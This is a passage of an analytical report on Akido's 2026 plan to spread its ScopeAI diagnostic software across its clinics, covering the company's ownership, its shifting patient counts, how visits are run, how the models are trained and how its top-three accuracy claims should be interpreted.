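# Akido's AI-native health system and its use of ScopeAI

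## What did Akido announce in July 2026?

Akido is a Los Angeles company that runs medical clinics and writes software for their staff. On 30 July 2026, Akido (2026) announced that it was building "the first AI-native health system in the United States" by expanding its main product, ScopeAI. ScopeAI is a set of large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to generate questions, answers and summaries in ordinary language. During a visit, ScopeAI listens, selects the next question for the patient, and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan for a doctor to approve. "AI-native health system" is Akido's own label for a care network built around AI, and it has no agreed or legal definition.

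Akido's model differs from an ordinary clinic mainly in who sits with the patient. Akido Labs' May 2025 release, *Akido Raises $60 Million Series B to Expand Reach of ScopeAI*, describes visits in which a medical assistant meets the patient and follows ScopeAI's prompts, while one doctor or other licensed clinician oversees a team of assistants. In the United States, medical assistants have limited clinical training and no licence to diagnose or prescribe. Outside the clinics, community health workers or caseworkers can take the assistant's place, meeting patients in shelters and encampments as part of street medicine, which is medical care for homeless people where they live.

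Public insurance is important to Akido's business. Medi-Cal pays for all of the company's street medicine in Los Angeles and Kern County, according to Fierce Healthcare's early 2026 article *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. Medi-Cal is California's version of Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together. Akido also works with commercial insurers and with Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

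### The plan

Akido said it would extend ScopeAI across its 100 clinics, its virtual care and its "field medicine" (its term for street medicine), according to Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S.* The network has "access to a population of 1 million patients" across its three markets, California, Rhode Island and New York City. On the same day, the company dropped "Labs" from its name, saying it had moved past research and development, and rebranded its clinics from Akido Care to Akido Medical. It also named a new head of engineering and a new chief AI architect, and set up an outside advisory council of clinicians, insurance executives and patient advocates.

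Akido gives the shortage of doctors as the reason for its plan. In May 2025 Akido Labs said the country needs more than 3 billion doctor visits a year and has 825 million available, but it cited no source for either number. MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics* reported the July plan alongside a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that the country could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. That would be less than a tenth of the roughly one million doctors now practising in the United States. By Akido's figures, Americans now get little more than a quarter of the visits they need. Both estimates point to a shortage, which is worse in some places and specialties than in others, but Akido's figures should not be treated as settled.

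Akido's headline was "Announces the First AI-Native Health System", but its opening sentence said the company "is building" one. MedTech Spectrum more cautiously reported "plans to build", while other coverage followed the headline. Akido announced on 30 July that it planned to spread ScopeAI through its existing network, most of which predates ScopeAI's use there.

### How Akido came by its clinics

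Prashant Samant, Jared Goodner and Sanjit Mahanti founded Akido in 2015 out of the Digital Health Lab at the University of Southern California. The start-up investor Y Combinator provided early funding. For its first seven years, Akido was a software supplier. Akido Labs (2022) listed clients including the Los Angeles Department of Health Services, the cities of Long Beach and Santa Monica, the Moffitt Cancer Center and the federal Food and Drug Administration. Its product at the time, a "Care Delivery Platform", used data about people's social and economic circumstances to predict who was likely to develop a chronic illness, so that someone could intervene early. The product description did not mention guiding patient interviews.

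Akido began providing care in September 2022 through Chaparral Medical Group, a multispecialty practice that had worked in the Pomona Valley, east of Los Angeles, for more than forty years. Akido called the deal a partnership. Chaparral's founder, Prasad Jeereddi, continued to run the group's daily medical work and also became Akido's chief medical officer. HIStalk Practice's *News 9/12/22* (2022), however, reported that Akido had acquired Chaparral, with its 36 locations, and the investment database Preqin's *Chaparral Medical Group, Inc* also records an acquisition. Both descriptions may be fair. California restricts companies that doctors do not own from owning medical practices, so such companies commonly manage a practice and take the economic benefit while a doctor remains the owner on paper. Akido has not published the terms, so it is unclear who legally owns the Californian practices.

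Akido's street medicine teams were next to use ScopeAI, starting in Los Angeles County encampments in 2023. By early 2026, the Los Angeles programme served 6,000 homeless people, according to Fierce Healthcare. Akido had a similar programme in Kern County and was starting one in the San Francisco Bay Area with the community organisations Future Communities Institute, Five Keys and Reimagine Freedom. Akido relies on such partners for introductions because they already run shelters and other services, and the people there know them.

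Akido has a different arrangement in Rhode Island, a joint venture that Rhode Island Primary Care Physicians Corporation (RIPCPC) announced in December 2023. RIPCPC dates from 1994 and represents more than 150 primary care practitioners, who look after more than 200,000 Rhode Islanders. It is an independent physician association, which the American Academy of Family Physicians guide *Independent Physician Associations (IPAs)* (2019) defines as a business organised and owned by a network of independent practices. The practices work together to cut overheads and negotiate contracts with insurers, but each still runs its own operations. RIPCPC provides its members with nurse care managers, pharmacy support, mental health services and help with quality measures.

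The venture's new RIPCPC board has five named members. Three are from Akido and two are doctors from the association, one of whom is the chair, so Akido can outvote the doctors on any decision that needs only a simple majority. Neither party stated what share of the corporation Akido owns, what it paid, or which decisions the doctors can block. State review was also lighter at the time of the deal, two years before the Rhode Island Attorney General (2026) issued a January 2026 rule requiring advance notice of certain deals involving medical groups.

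A majority on the association's board also doesn't necessarily give Akido control over how member doctors see patients. The member practices were independent before the venture, and RIPCPC still described its support services as "preserving community-based practices" when it announced the venture. Akido may be able to offer ScopeAI to those doctors on good terms, or build it into the association's services, but nothing public suggests that it can require them to use it. This matters for the July plan because Rhode Island accounts for a large part of the network that Akido counts as its own.

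Akido has published least about New York. In May 2025 it described a new programme there for ride-share and for-hire drivers, which would address "specific chronic diseases" that it did not name. Most such drivers are contractors without employer health insurance, and they sit for long hours, so the case for such a service is obvious. Akido did not give the number of drivers, clinics or doctors in that release. In January 2026 it hired Matt Siegler, until then chief growth and strategy officer of the city's public hospital system, to run its whole provider network, and Fierce Healthcare linked the appointment to expansion in California and New York.

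### A million patients, or access to them

News reports differed most on the largest number in Akido's July announcement. Healthcare Innovation reported Akido's phrase as "access to a population of 1 million patients". *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026), an article on the trade site HIT Consultant, changed this to an expansion "serving 1 million patients" and later to "care access to 1 million covered lives". MedTech Spectrum wrote that the initiative "will provide" ScopeAI-enabled care to a population of about a million. These are three different claims. In American insurance, a covered life is a person who belongs to a health plan, whether or not that person ever sees a doctor.

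In a release of 22 January about new executives, Akido Labs (2026) wrote that it was "now serving over 500,000 patients" in the same three states. That was half the number it gave in July, and "serving" was a plainer verb than the one it used then.

| Date | Patients, as worded at the time | Clinics | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | network "currently covers more than 250,000 patients" | 36 (Chaparral's locations) | Akido Labs; HIStalk Practice |
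| December 2023 | "just under half a million", with Rhode Island | no figure | RIPCPC |
| May 2025 | "a patient base of nearly half a million" | "90" and "nearly 100" | Akido Labs |
| January 2026 | "serving over 500,000 patients" | no figure | Akido Labs |
| July 2026 | "access to a population of 1 million patients" | 100 | Healthcare Innovation |

On these figures, the patient count barely changed for two years and then doubled in six months. Neither Akido nor the press has explained the difference. Akido may really have taken on half a million people. In January it expected "rapid expansion" during 2026, and virtual care can add patients without adding buildings. But growth on that scale would normally bring new contracts, partners or clinics, and the coverage of the July release mentions none. The change of wording suggests a simpler explanation, that Akido changed what it was counting.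 "Access to a population" could mean everyone whose insurance would let them use an Akido clinic, everyone whom an insurer has assigned to an Akido doctor, or conceivably everyone who lives within reach of a clinic.

The number of doctors is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In May 2025 Akido had more than 240 providers (doctors and other licensed clinicians) for nearly half a million patients, or around 2,000 patients each, which is a large but ordinary load for an American primary care doctor. If the staff had not grown by July 2026, a million patients would mean more than 4,000 each. That is possible if, as Akido argues, ScopeAI lets a doctor look after many more people, but it would be a striking result and Akido did not report it.

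The older, smaller counts also need careful reading. After the Akido deal, Chaparral Medical Group described itself as "responsible for more than 250,000 patients" in Southern California, and Akido used the word "covers" in 2022. A California medical group can be responsible for people whom a health plan has assigned to it but who have not come in for years. This is a legitimate way to count, and insurers pay on that basis, but it is a poor guide to how many people see an Akido clinician in a given year. Neither that number nor the number of patients who have had a visit with ScopeAI is public. The 200,000 patients in Rhode Island, about two-fifths of Akido's half million, entered the total through a joint venture. They belong to independent practices that had most of them long before Akido arrived.

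### "First" and "AI-native"

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which keeps a register of American health systems, counts an organisation as a health system only if it includes at least one hospital and at least one group of doctors offering both primary and specialist care, under common ownership or joint management. Akido, with 26 specialties, meets the requirement about doctors but not the one about hospitals. It describes its clinics, virtual care and field medicine, and does not claim to have a hospital.

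Akido has an indirect link to hospitals through its partner RIPCPC. In 2014 RIPCPC and the hospital systems Care New England and South County Health formed an accountable care organisation, a group of providers that takes joint responsibility for the cost and quality of its patients' care. This arrangement does not give Akido ownership or management of any hospital ward. By contrast, Siegler's former employer, NYC Health + Hospitals, runs the hospitals that treat its patients when they are seriously ill. It is the largest municipal health system in the country and serves more than a million patients. Akido patients who need an operation or a hospital bed have to go to another organisation.

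"Provider network", the phrase Akido used in January, describes the business better than "health system". Objecting to the name alone may be pedantic, since many companies use "health system" loosely and no law stops them. The definition still marks a practical limit on the plan, because ScopeAI would reach the care a patient gets in a clinic, on a screen or in the street, but not the most dangerous and expensive part.

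The claim to be "first" is harder to test because it depends on the noun that follows. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called another company, Doctronic, "the AI-native health platform". On 15 July, two weeks before Akido's announcement, Andor Health and Psynergy Health (2026) said that they were creating the world's first "AI-native clinical services operating system", including an AI doctor that "owns clinical outcomes", and that together they reached more than 20 million patients. Akido Labs had already described itself to job applicants as "the first AI-native care provider". A platform, an operating system, a care provider and a health system can each be called the first of its kind, and without a fixed definition of "AI-native", no rival can show that it was earlier.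 Andor and Psynergy's claim to reach 20 million patients also suggests that Akido is not the only company to describe its size with a vague verb.

Akido's claim also seems inconsistent with its earlier statements. The January release was about accelerating "growth of its AI-native health system", which seems to describe something that already existed, but by July the company was building it. The January phrase may have referred loosely to the existing network, in which ScopeAI had a limited place, and the July announcement may mark the decision to use the software everywhere. If so, the label describes an ambition, and it would be useful to know how far along Akido is.

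### How far ScopeAI has spread

Akido's news in July 2026 was its plan to spread ScopeAI through clinics it already had, as the number of clinics had barely changed. A May 2025 release from Akido Labs gave the number as both "90 clinics" and "nearly 100". Fierce Healthcare repeated "nearly 100" early in 2026, and the figure in July was 100. The company therefore added at most ten clinics in fourteen months, and part of that increase may be rounding.

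The number of Akido clinics using ScopeAI is unknown. Early in 2026 Fierce Healthcare reported that the software was used in cardiology, endocrinology, pulmonology, rheumatology, primary care and street medicine. The first five are clinic specialties, out of the 26 that Akido offers. Because they include primary care, the list is consistent with either most of the clinics or only a handful using ScopeAI. At about the same time, reporters for the Californian news organisation CalMatters wrote in LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier* that it was in use "in a few target areas", which makes a handful more likely. They also gave one of the few concrete totals, reporting that street medicine teams in Los Angeles County had seen more than 5,000 patients since 2023. That is about one in a hundred of the half million patients Akido claimed in January 2026.

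Akido does not appear to have reported any progress since July. By early December 2026, there was no public count of clinics that had adopted ScopeAI, no timetable for the rest, and no announcement on whether the independent practices in Rhode Island had agreed to use it.

It is also unclear which version of the product Akido plans to spread. In 2025 the company described a ScopeAI visit as having a medical assistant in the room and a doctor supervising, and as late as January 2026 it said it was building "AI-powered doctors". In July it presented ScopeAI more as an aid to physicians. Healthcare Innovation summarised it as software that listens during the visit and "hands the physician a diagnostic head start". Samant, the chief executive, told the press that ScopeAI removes "the administrative weight of the visit" and leaves physicians to do what only a human doctor can. MedTech Spectrum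 quoted Jocelyn Dee, an Akido street medicine physician, on using it herself with a patient in an encampment: "ScopeAI gets me to the real issue fast."

Akido has not said whether doctors at the 100 clinics will work with a listening assistant or approve plans for patients whom somebody else interviewed. These are very different roles, and the July wording fits either. The company may well use both, with a doctor present in some clinics and not in others.

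## How does a ScopeAI visit work?

In the kind of visit Akido has described most fully, the doctor is not in the room. A medical assistant or outreach worker sits with the patient, opens ScopeAI on a tablet or laptop, and reads its questions aloud. ScopeAI records and transcribes the conversation, and selects each new question based on the patient's earlier answers. Fierce Healthcare reported that street medicine teams can also combine the interview with scattered medical records and information about the patient's social needs.

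The interview can be long. In a 2025 talk at the technology conference Web Summit, Akido's founders spoke of 45-minute consultations in the company's Southern California clinics, according to the conference's summary, *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI*. Web Summit generated the summary with AI from an AI transcript and encourages readers to verify important information, so its details are less reliable than a recording.

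Once ScopeAI has enough information, it drafts a note for the doctor. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that the note contains a summary of the visit, the most likely diagnosis, two or three alternatives, and recommended next steps, with a justification for each diagnosis and recommendation. The next steps can include tests and prescriptions. The alternatives and justifications matter because the doctor may have no other contact with the patient. If the note suggests asthma but also lists heart failure and explains why it ranks lower, the doctor can check that reasoning rather than just accept or reject asthma. However, a language model's written reasons don't always match the calculation that produced its answer, so a sensible justification doesn't prove that the diagnosis is sound.

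According to LAist, the doctor usually reviews the note the same day and can approve the plan, change it or, in a more complex case, arrange to see the patient. In street medicine, the information goes to the doctor's own device. The doctor then places any orders through the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. A licensed clinician approves every recommendation, including diagnoses and prescriptions, according to a January release from Future Communities Institute (2026), Akido's partner in the Bay Area.

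### Who asks the questions

Akido has sometimes looked for interviewers with no clinical background. In *AI Care Facilitator*, a job advert online by May 2025, Akido sought people to run ScopeAI interviews in Rancho Cucamonga and Pomona, east of Los Angeles. Patients would know them as their "Care Guide". Akido preferred medical assistants and medical scribes but encouraged people with customer service experience to apply. The pay was $45,760 to $52,000 a year. On stage at Web Summit, chief technology officer Jared Goodner played a "non-clinical concierge" who followed ScopeAI's prompts, while chief executive Prashant Samant played the patient.

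Besides reading from a screen, facilitators check and correct the transcript before the doctor sees it, and answer the doctor's questions about the conversation. The correction is important because the facilitator is the only person other than the patient who heard what the patient said, but it is hard to do without medical training. For example, hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, sounds like hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety, and a facilitator who used to work in a shop could easily miss the wrong name in a transcript.

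The duties in the advert don't include examining the patient or taking measurements such as blood pressure. Other clinic staff may do that, and a later Akido advert for a medical assistant in Rhode Island listed vital signs among the duties. An outreach worker in an encampment may have no such help. Without it, ScopeAI has to work mainly from what the patient says and any records Akido holds, and a doctor who wants to know how the patient's lungs sound has to arrange a visit.

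### The demonstration for CalMatters

Akido demonstrated ScopeAI to CalMatters with an imaginary patient, a 56-year-old woman who complained of trouble breathing. ScopeAI responded with several follow-up questions about her symptoms. CalMatters did not list them, but a doctor would normally want to know whether she smokes, when the problem began, and whether she has chest pain or swollen legs. At this stage of a real visit, the outreach worker would ask the patient ScopeAI's questions, keep her comfortable and make sure that ScopeAI captures her answers.

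ScopeAI then suggested a diagnosis of "COPD or chronic bronchitis". COPD, or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, is a lasting narrowing of the airways, usually from smoking. Chronic bronchitis, a long-term cough with mucus, often accompanies it. ScopeAI also suggested a chest X-ray, which can reveal other causes of breathlessness such as pneumonia, and spirometry, in which the patient blows hard into a tube that measures how much air comes out and how fast. Finally, it proposed prescribing an albuterol inhaler, which relaxes the muscles around the airways and can bring relief within minutes.

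The doctor would receive all of this as a draft. The plan in the demonstration was conventional, and spirometry is the standard way to confirm COPD. The doctor would still have to decide whether to prescribe the inhaler before the test results came back, and whether the patient's answers left open a more dangerous explanation, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. If they did, the doctor could add a test or arrange to see the patient that day.

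In the demonstration, ScopeAI chose what to ask and worked out what the answers meant, which most people would consider the core of a doctor's visit. The doctor contributed afterwards. Because the patient was imaginary, the demonstration shows how the work is divided but not how often ScopeAI is right.

### The models and their training

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that ScopeAI used different language models for different steps of the visit, such as choosing follow-up questions and listing likely conditions. Most were fine-tuned versions of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets other companies download and modify. ScopeAI also used Claude models, from the AI company Anthropic, to some extent.

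Splitting up the work lets Akido improve or replace one part without disturbing the others, but an early mistake can affect everything after it. If the model that chooses questions never selects one about the breathless woman's legs, the model that lists conditions is less likely to include heart failure, however good it is at diagnosis.

A company fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on examples of a particular task. For ScopeAI, an example might pair the first ten minutes of an interview with the question an experienced doctor asked next. The training software compares the model's output with the doctor's question and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. After many examples, the model tends to ask what those doctors would have asked, though it can also pick up their bad habits.

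Akido has said little about where its examples come from. In May 2025 Akido Labs referred to a proprietary collection of over 10 million "patient case studies", which the Future Communities Institute release described as "real patient cases". That is about twenty times the number of patients Akido said it had at the time, so a "case" may be a single visit rather than a person, or many cases may have come from outside Akido's clinics. According to Web Summit's summary, Akido spent six years compiling them. Even if that work ended in 2025, it would have begun about three years before Akido took over its first medical group. That group's older records could explain some of the total, but Akido has not given a breakdown.

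Doctors who review ScopeAI's notes also help to train it. Akido Labs said that it continuously refines the system with clinicians' feedback, using a form of RLHF, which normally stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. SiliconANGLE (2025) similarly described the aim of Akido's method as changing the model's behaviour "to maximize desired outcomes". Akido has not published the details, but doctors' corrections could serve as training data. For example, if a doctor changed the breathless woman's diagnosis from COPD to heart failure, Akido could store the interview with the corrected diagnosis and train the model to prefer that answer in similar cases.

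This feedback teaches ScopeAI what doctors accept, which is not always what the patient has. If a doctor approves a wrong diagnosis, the system learns from the mistake, and the error may emerge only weeks later through a test or a hospital admission. Akido is better placed than most software companies to learn from such cases because it runs clinics and can follow its own patients. Matt Rothstein, its new head of engineering, made much the same argument in a mid-2026 interview with Fierce Healthcare, *How Akido Labs' new head of engineering brings consumer product thinking*, where one of his priorities was to tighten the "feedback loop" between clinical outcomes and the technology. That suggests Akido saw room for improvement, although he did not explain which outcomes already reach the models.

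Rothstein also mentioned a "custom medical technology stack" but did not name any language models, and neither did press coverage of the July announcement. The September 2025 account is therefore the most recent public description of what ScopeAI runs on. Akido may well have changed some of the models since then, because separate parts are easy to swap.

### When and where Akido first used it

Sources disagree about when ScopeAI was first used with patients. LAist reported that street medicine teams started using it in 2023, and *Prashant Samant*, a short Los Angeles Times profile of the chief executive, gave the same year for the launch. According to Web Summit's AI-generated summary, research and development ended in 2023 and the first "AI-run patient visit" took place in 2024, in cardiology. The summary could be wrong, or the dates could both be right if the street teams began with an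 early version that helped a doctor or worker take notes and ask questions, and Akido counted a visit as "AI-run" only once the software led the whole interview. Akido hasn't published a product history that would settle the question.

Cardiology was a reasonable place to start in the clinics because heart patients often have long histories and many prescriptions, and much of their follow-up depends on careful questions about breathlessness, swelling and chest pain. By January 2026 Akido had added four more clinic specialties, including rheumatology and primary care. Rothstein gave the same list in a mid-2026 interview, so there is no sign that ScopeAI entered a new specialty in the first half of the year.

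It is also not entirely clear where ScopeAI is used. On 27 January 2026, CalMatters reported that Akido "uses AI" in clinics in California and Rhode Island and with ride-share drivers in New York. A day later, the Future Communities Institute release mentioned only the Southern California clinics as places where ScopeAI supported patient visits. The difference may arise because "AI" could include Akido's other software. Outside Akido's own clinics, Reimagine Freedom, which works with women who have been in jail or prison, began testing ScopeAI at its Los Angeles clinic in November 2025.

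### Three roles for the doctor

Many American doctors already use an AI scribe, a much more limited tool than ScopeAI. Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)* explains that a scribe listens to the visit, filters out small talk and turns the medical information into a note for the chart. Clinicians then review, edit and approve the summary, according to Dartmouth Health's *Will an AI Scribe Improve Your Doctor Visit?* The doctor still asks the questions and makes the diagnosis. A doctor who heard the patient say "right knee" has a fair chance of noticing if the scribe writes "left knee".

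ScopeAI does more than a scribe even when a doctor uses it. Jocelyn Dee, the street medicine doctor Akido quoted in July, said of the software, "It knows what to ask", according to MedTech Spectrum. She meets patients herself, often without a chart. ScopeAI may influence which questions she asks and which diagnosis she considers first, but she can see whether a patient is pale or short of breath and can ignore a suggestion during the visit.

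With asynchronous review, the doctor approves or corrects the plan after the interview, without speaking to the patient. The doctor relies on the transcript, the note and whatever the worker remembers.

| | AI scribe | ScopeAI with a doctor in the visit | ScopeAI with asynchronous review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks to the patient | Doctor | Doctor | Medical assistant or outreach worker |
| Who chooses the questions | Doctor | Doctor, with ScopeAI's suggestions | ScopeAI |
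| Who drafts the diagnosis | Doctor | ScopeAI, with the doctor present | ScopeAI |
| What the doctor can check the draft against | The patient and the doctor's own memory | The patient and the doctor's own memory | The transcript, any records and the worker's answers |

The doctor's role in an Akido visit does not always follow the same pattern. Web Summit's summary says a doctor reviews and modifies the plan "in real-time", which would allow a doctor in another room to send back a question while the patient is still there. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026), Matt Siegler, who runs Akido's provider network, said that the outreach worker's interview produces a record, which the doctor reviews before having "a more informed conversation with the patient". Siegler added that 65% of street medicine patients see a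 provider on the day they enrol, but he did not specify whether a remote review counts.

These differences matter for safety. A doctor who talks to the breathless woman for five minutes may hear her struggling to finish a sentence, a warning sign that could easily be missing from a transcript. Asynchronous review saves the most time because it removes that conversation, but it also makes the doctor more dependent on ScopeAI having asked the right questions.

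### From "AI doctor" to "diagnostic head start"

In 2025 Goodner told MIT Technology Review that Akido's focus was on what it could do to "pull the doctor out of the visit". The Los Angeles Times profile called ScopeAI "the world's first AI doctor". In January 2026 the Future Communities Institute release described it as "the first AI system capable of running a comprehensive patient visit".

The July wording again presented the doctor as central to the visit. A "diagnostic head start", or support for what Samant called "investigative intake" (the questioning that comes before a diagnosis), sounds like preparation for the doctor, whereas a system that runs a comprehensive visit sounds like a replacement for most of the doctor's part in it.

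It is less clear that the visits themselves have changed. In June 2026, weeks before the announcement, Akido's careers page still opened with "Akido builds AI-powered doctors" and said two sentences later that its AI "empowers doctors". The company seems to have used both descriptions at once. Engineers looking for a job and doctors worried about being replaced may respond to different pitches, and a press release about 100 clinics has to reassure the doctors who work in them. Healthcare Innovation described the outreach-worker model again in its article on the July announcement, but that passage repeats the magazine's February report almost word for word, so it isn't new evidence of how Akido was working in the summer.

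The July wording could also reflect a real change of plan. Akido may have found that many doctors prefer to use ScopeAI themselves, or that established clinics cannot easily hand their interviews to assistants. The company has not reported what share of its visits have a doctor present, so it is hard to tell whether its practice has changed or only its marketing.

Akido has not specified the arrangement in the 100 clinics, but its job adverts give some clues. The facilitator in Rancho Cucamonga or Pomona would work some evenings and weekends and help doctors see more patients "during peak clinic hours". This suggests that assistants may lead interviews alongside ordinary appointments and continue after some of the doctors have gone home. Akido's *Medical Assistant Lead*, which was online by July 2026, is an advert for a certified medical assistant to help open a new primary care clinic, a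 "Scope AI Clinic" in Rhode Island. The assistant would register patients, take their vital signs and help run "asynchronous and AI-supported patient routing workflows". Akido compared the job to that of an air traffic controller who makes sure that patients get "the appropriate level of care".

If the Rhode Island clinic routes patients, some would presumably go straight to a clinician, while others would have an interview that a doctor reviews later. One advert is weak evidence about a network of 100 clinics, but it suggests that Akido may use both arrangements in the same clinic and decide for each patient how much a doctor is involved.

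## How accurate are ScopeAI's diagnoses?

Akido has reported two accuracy figures for ScopeAI, 92% and 99%. It has also mentioned a much larger test but does not seem to have published the result. No outside group appears to have tested ScopeAI, so the rest of the evidence is research on similar systems.

MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that before Akido used ScopeAI in a new specialty, it ran the software on historical data and checked that the correct diagnosis was among the top three suggestions at least 92% of the time. In January 2026, LAist carried a CalMatters report saying that, according to Akido, the top three suggestions include the correct diagnosis 99% of the time.

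The rise from 92% to 99% in four months may not be an improvement, because the two numbers probably measure different things. The 92% was a minimum for entering a specialty, and ScopeAI may have exceeded it easily in some specialties. The 99% seems to describe ScopeAI's actual performance, although Akido did not specify which cases it covers, over what period, or who decided what the correct diagnosis was. Akido also has not reported how often its own doctors would have listed the right diagnosis for the same patients. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 99% is impressive or the cases were easy.

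### The 203,000-encounter test

The July 2026 announcement introduced a benchmark called the Total Addressable Medical Situation Space (TAMSS). Pennic reported that Akido had used it to evaluate ScopeAI against 203,000 real-world encounters, including complex chronic conditions and "unscripted patient presentations", but gave no score. By early December 2026, Akido did not appear to have published the benchmark's method, data or results.

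Chance would have little effect on the score in a test of that size. If a system scores p on n cases, the standard error of the score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score of 99% on 203,000 cases, this is about 0.02 percentage points, so chance would rarely move the result by more than 0.04 points either way. However, a large sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative cases. If most of the encounters were routine follow-ups, for example, the score would mainly measure how well ScopeAI handles those.

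To interpret a TAMSS score, readers need to know where the encounters came from, such as visits that ScopeAI guided or older records from Akido's medical groups. They also need to know whether Akido kept those encounters out of ScopeAI's training data, since a model can do well on cases just because it trained on them. The benchmark's name suggests that it tries to map every situation a clinic might face. That map would be much more useful if Akido reported results for each part rather than a single average.

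In its guide to evaluating AI tools, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors to ask whether a developer has clearly disclosed its data sources, methods and limitations. TAMSS's developer does not seem to have done so yet.

### What top-three accuracy measures

The formula is simple:

Top-three accuracy = (cases with the correct diagnosis among the first three suggestions) ÷ (all cases tested)

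A system with 92% top-three accuracy would omit the right diagnosis from its top three suggestions in 80 of 1,000 visits, compared with 10 at 99% accuracy. If each of the first 5,000 street medicine patients in Los Angeles County had needed a diagnosis, the system would have missed about 400 at the lower rate and about 50 at the higher rate.

This kind of miss is hard for the reviewing doctor to correct, because if the right diagnosis isn't among the first three, the doctor may have to think of it unprompted, without having met the patient.

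Top-three accuracy also gives full credit when the right diagnosis is ranked third. It can be much higher than top-one accuracy, which counts only a system's first choice. On one of the two sets of cases in *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing disease from pathology images, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis 37.8% of the time but had it in the top three 55.1% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 25.2% and 33.9%. Reading pathology images is very different from interviewing a patient with a cough, so these scores don't predict ScopeAI's. But with gaps this wide, ScopeAI's top-one accuracy, which Akido has not published, can't be inferred from its top-three accuracy.

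Top-three accuracy is still a reasonable test of a tool that gives a doctor a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors themselves work from such a list, called a differential diagnosis, and order tests to narrow it down. If a blood clot in the lung is third on the list for a breathless patient, the doctor can order a scan to confirm it or rule it out. The measure is a weaker test of a system whose first suggestion usually becomes the treatment plan.

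Scores also depend on how broad a diagnosis can be and still count as correct. In Akido's demonstration for CalMatters, ScopeAI suggested "COPD or chronic bronchitis", listing two related conditions as one entry. A lenient marker might accept "lung disease" for either, while a strict one might require the type and severity. Akido has not described its marking rules, which could easily change the score by several percentage points.

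### How an average can hide dangerous misses

Suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 950 have common problems and 50 have dangerous ones such as a heart attack or sepsis. These numbers are invented, as are the accuracy rates that follow. If the software lists the right diagnosis for 99% of the common cases and 60% of the dangerous ones, its overall score is:

(950 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.60) ÷ 1,000 = 97%

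The software misses about 10 of the common cases and 20 of the dangerous ones, so two-thirds of its misses are among the 5% of patients with dangerous conditions. If it never listed a dangerous condition, it would still score 94%, above Akido's 92% threshold.

Akido tests each specialty separately, so good results in primary care can't make up for poor ones in cardiology. But the same problem can arise within a specialty. Most people who visit a cardiology clinic have stable, familiar conditions, and good results for them could make up for poor ones for the few in immediate danger.

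Some researchers have designed scores that make this kind of imbalance easier to see. To calculate one, PrIME-LLM, they plot a model's results in five domains, including differential diagnosis, choice of tests and management, on a radar chart and measure the area of the resulting shape. A model that is excellent in one domain and poor in the others gets a low score, according to Peter Attia MD. A simpler option would be for Akido to publish top-three accuracy for a short list of emergencies that a clinic must not miss, along with the number of cases of each.

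### What old records cannot show

Akido's 92% threshold relied on historical data, which is a sensible place to start because the software's mistakes can't put patients at risk. The main problem is that the recorded diagnosis may be wrong. For example, a doctor may have treated a patient for acid reflux when the patient had heart disease, which another hospital found a month later. The test would then count reflux as the correct answer and heart disease as an error.

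Errors in the records also make a score of 99% harder to explain. Suppose 5% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. A system that always listed the patient's true condition would score only about 95%, unless its lists also happened to include the wrong diagnoses. A score of 99% on old records would therefore suggest that the records were unusually clean, that the marking was generous or that many of the answers were easy to find. Follow-up visits are a likely source of easy answers, because if a patient's chart already lists heart failure, it is easy to put heart failure in the top three.

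If the 99% comes from live visits instead, the reviewing doctors saw ScopeAI's suggestions before settling on a diagnosis. If Akido treats the doctor's final choice as correct, the score partly measures how often doctors choose from ScopeAI's list. Akido has not said that it measures accuracy this way, but it would be the easiest method because its doctors already approve or correct every note.

Tests on old records also leave out the interview. In most of these records, a doctor had already chosen the questions and written down the answers that mattered. A note that mentions "swelling in both ankles" already contains an important clue to heart failure. In a ScopeAI visit, the software has to generate the question about the ankles, and an outreach worker has to get a clear answer from someone who may be tired, intoxicated or distrustful. Tests on old records can't measure how often ScopeAI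 fails to ask a question it should.

Results from one group of patients may not hold for another, either. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for an investment fund of the California Health Care Foundation, told CalMatters that an algorithm that is accurate in Los Angeles might work less well in the Bay Area. The July plan would use ScopeAI much more widely in Rhode Island and New York City, where the patients, their illnesses and doctors' record-keeping may all differ.

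A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a treatment plan that the patient can follow. Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, described treating a homeless man for scabies, a skin infestation that he would normally treat with a shampoo or body wash. The man had no access to a shower, so Feldman prescribed an oral drug that needed a second dose a week later. Feldman could hand over both doses at once and risk their loss or theft, send the man to a pharmacy, or try to find him again. He thought that AI might not ask whether the patient had access to a shower. Akido could presumably get ScopeAI to ask, and the outreach worker would probably know the answer.

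### How similar systems have performed

The closest published comparison comes from Doctronic, which Utah allows to renew prescriptions by AI. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) examined 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient typed answers to Doctronic's questions, for a median of 8.4 minutes, and then had a video visit with a clinician. The patients were real, and the AI gathered the history itself, as ScopeAI does.

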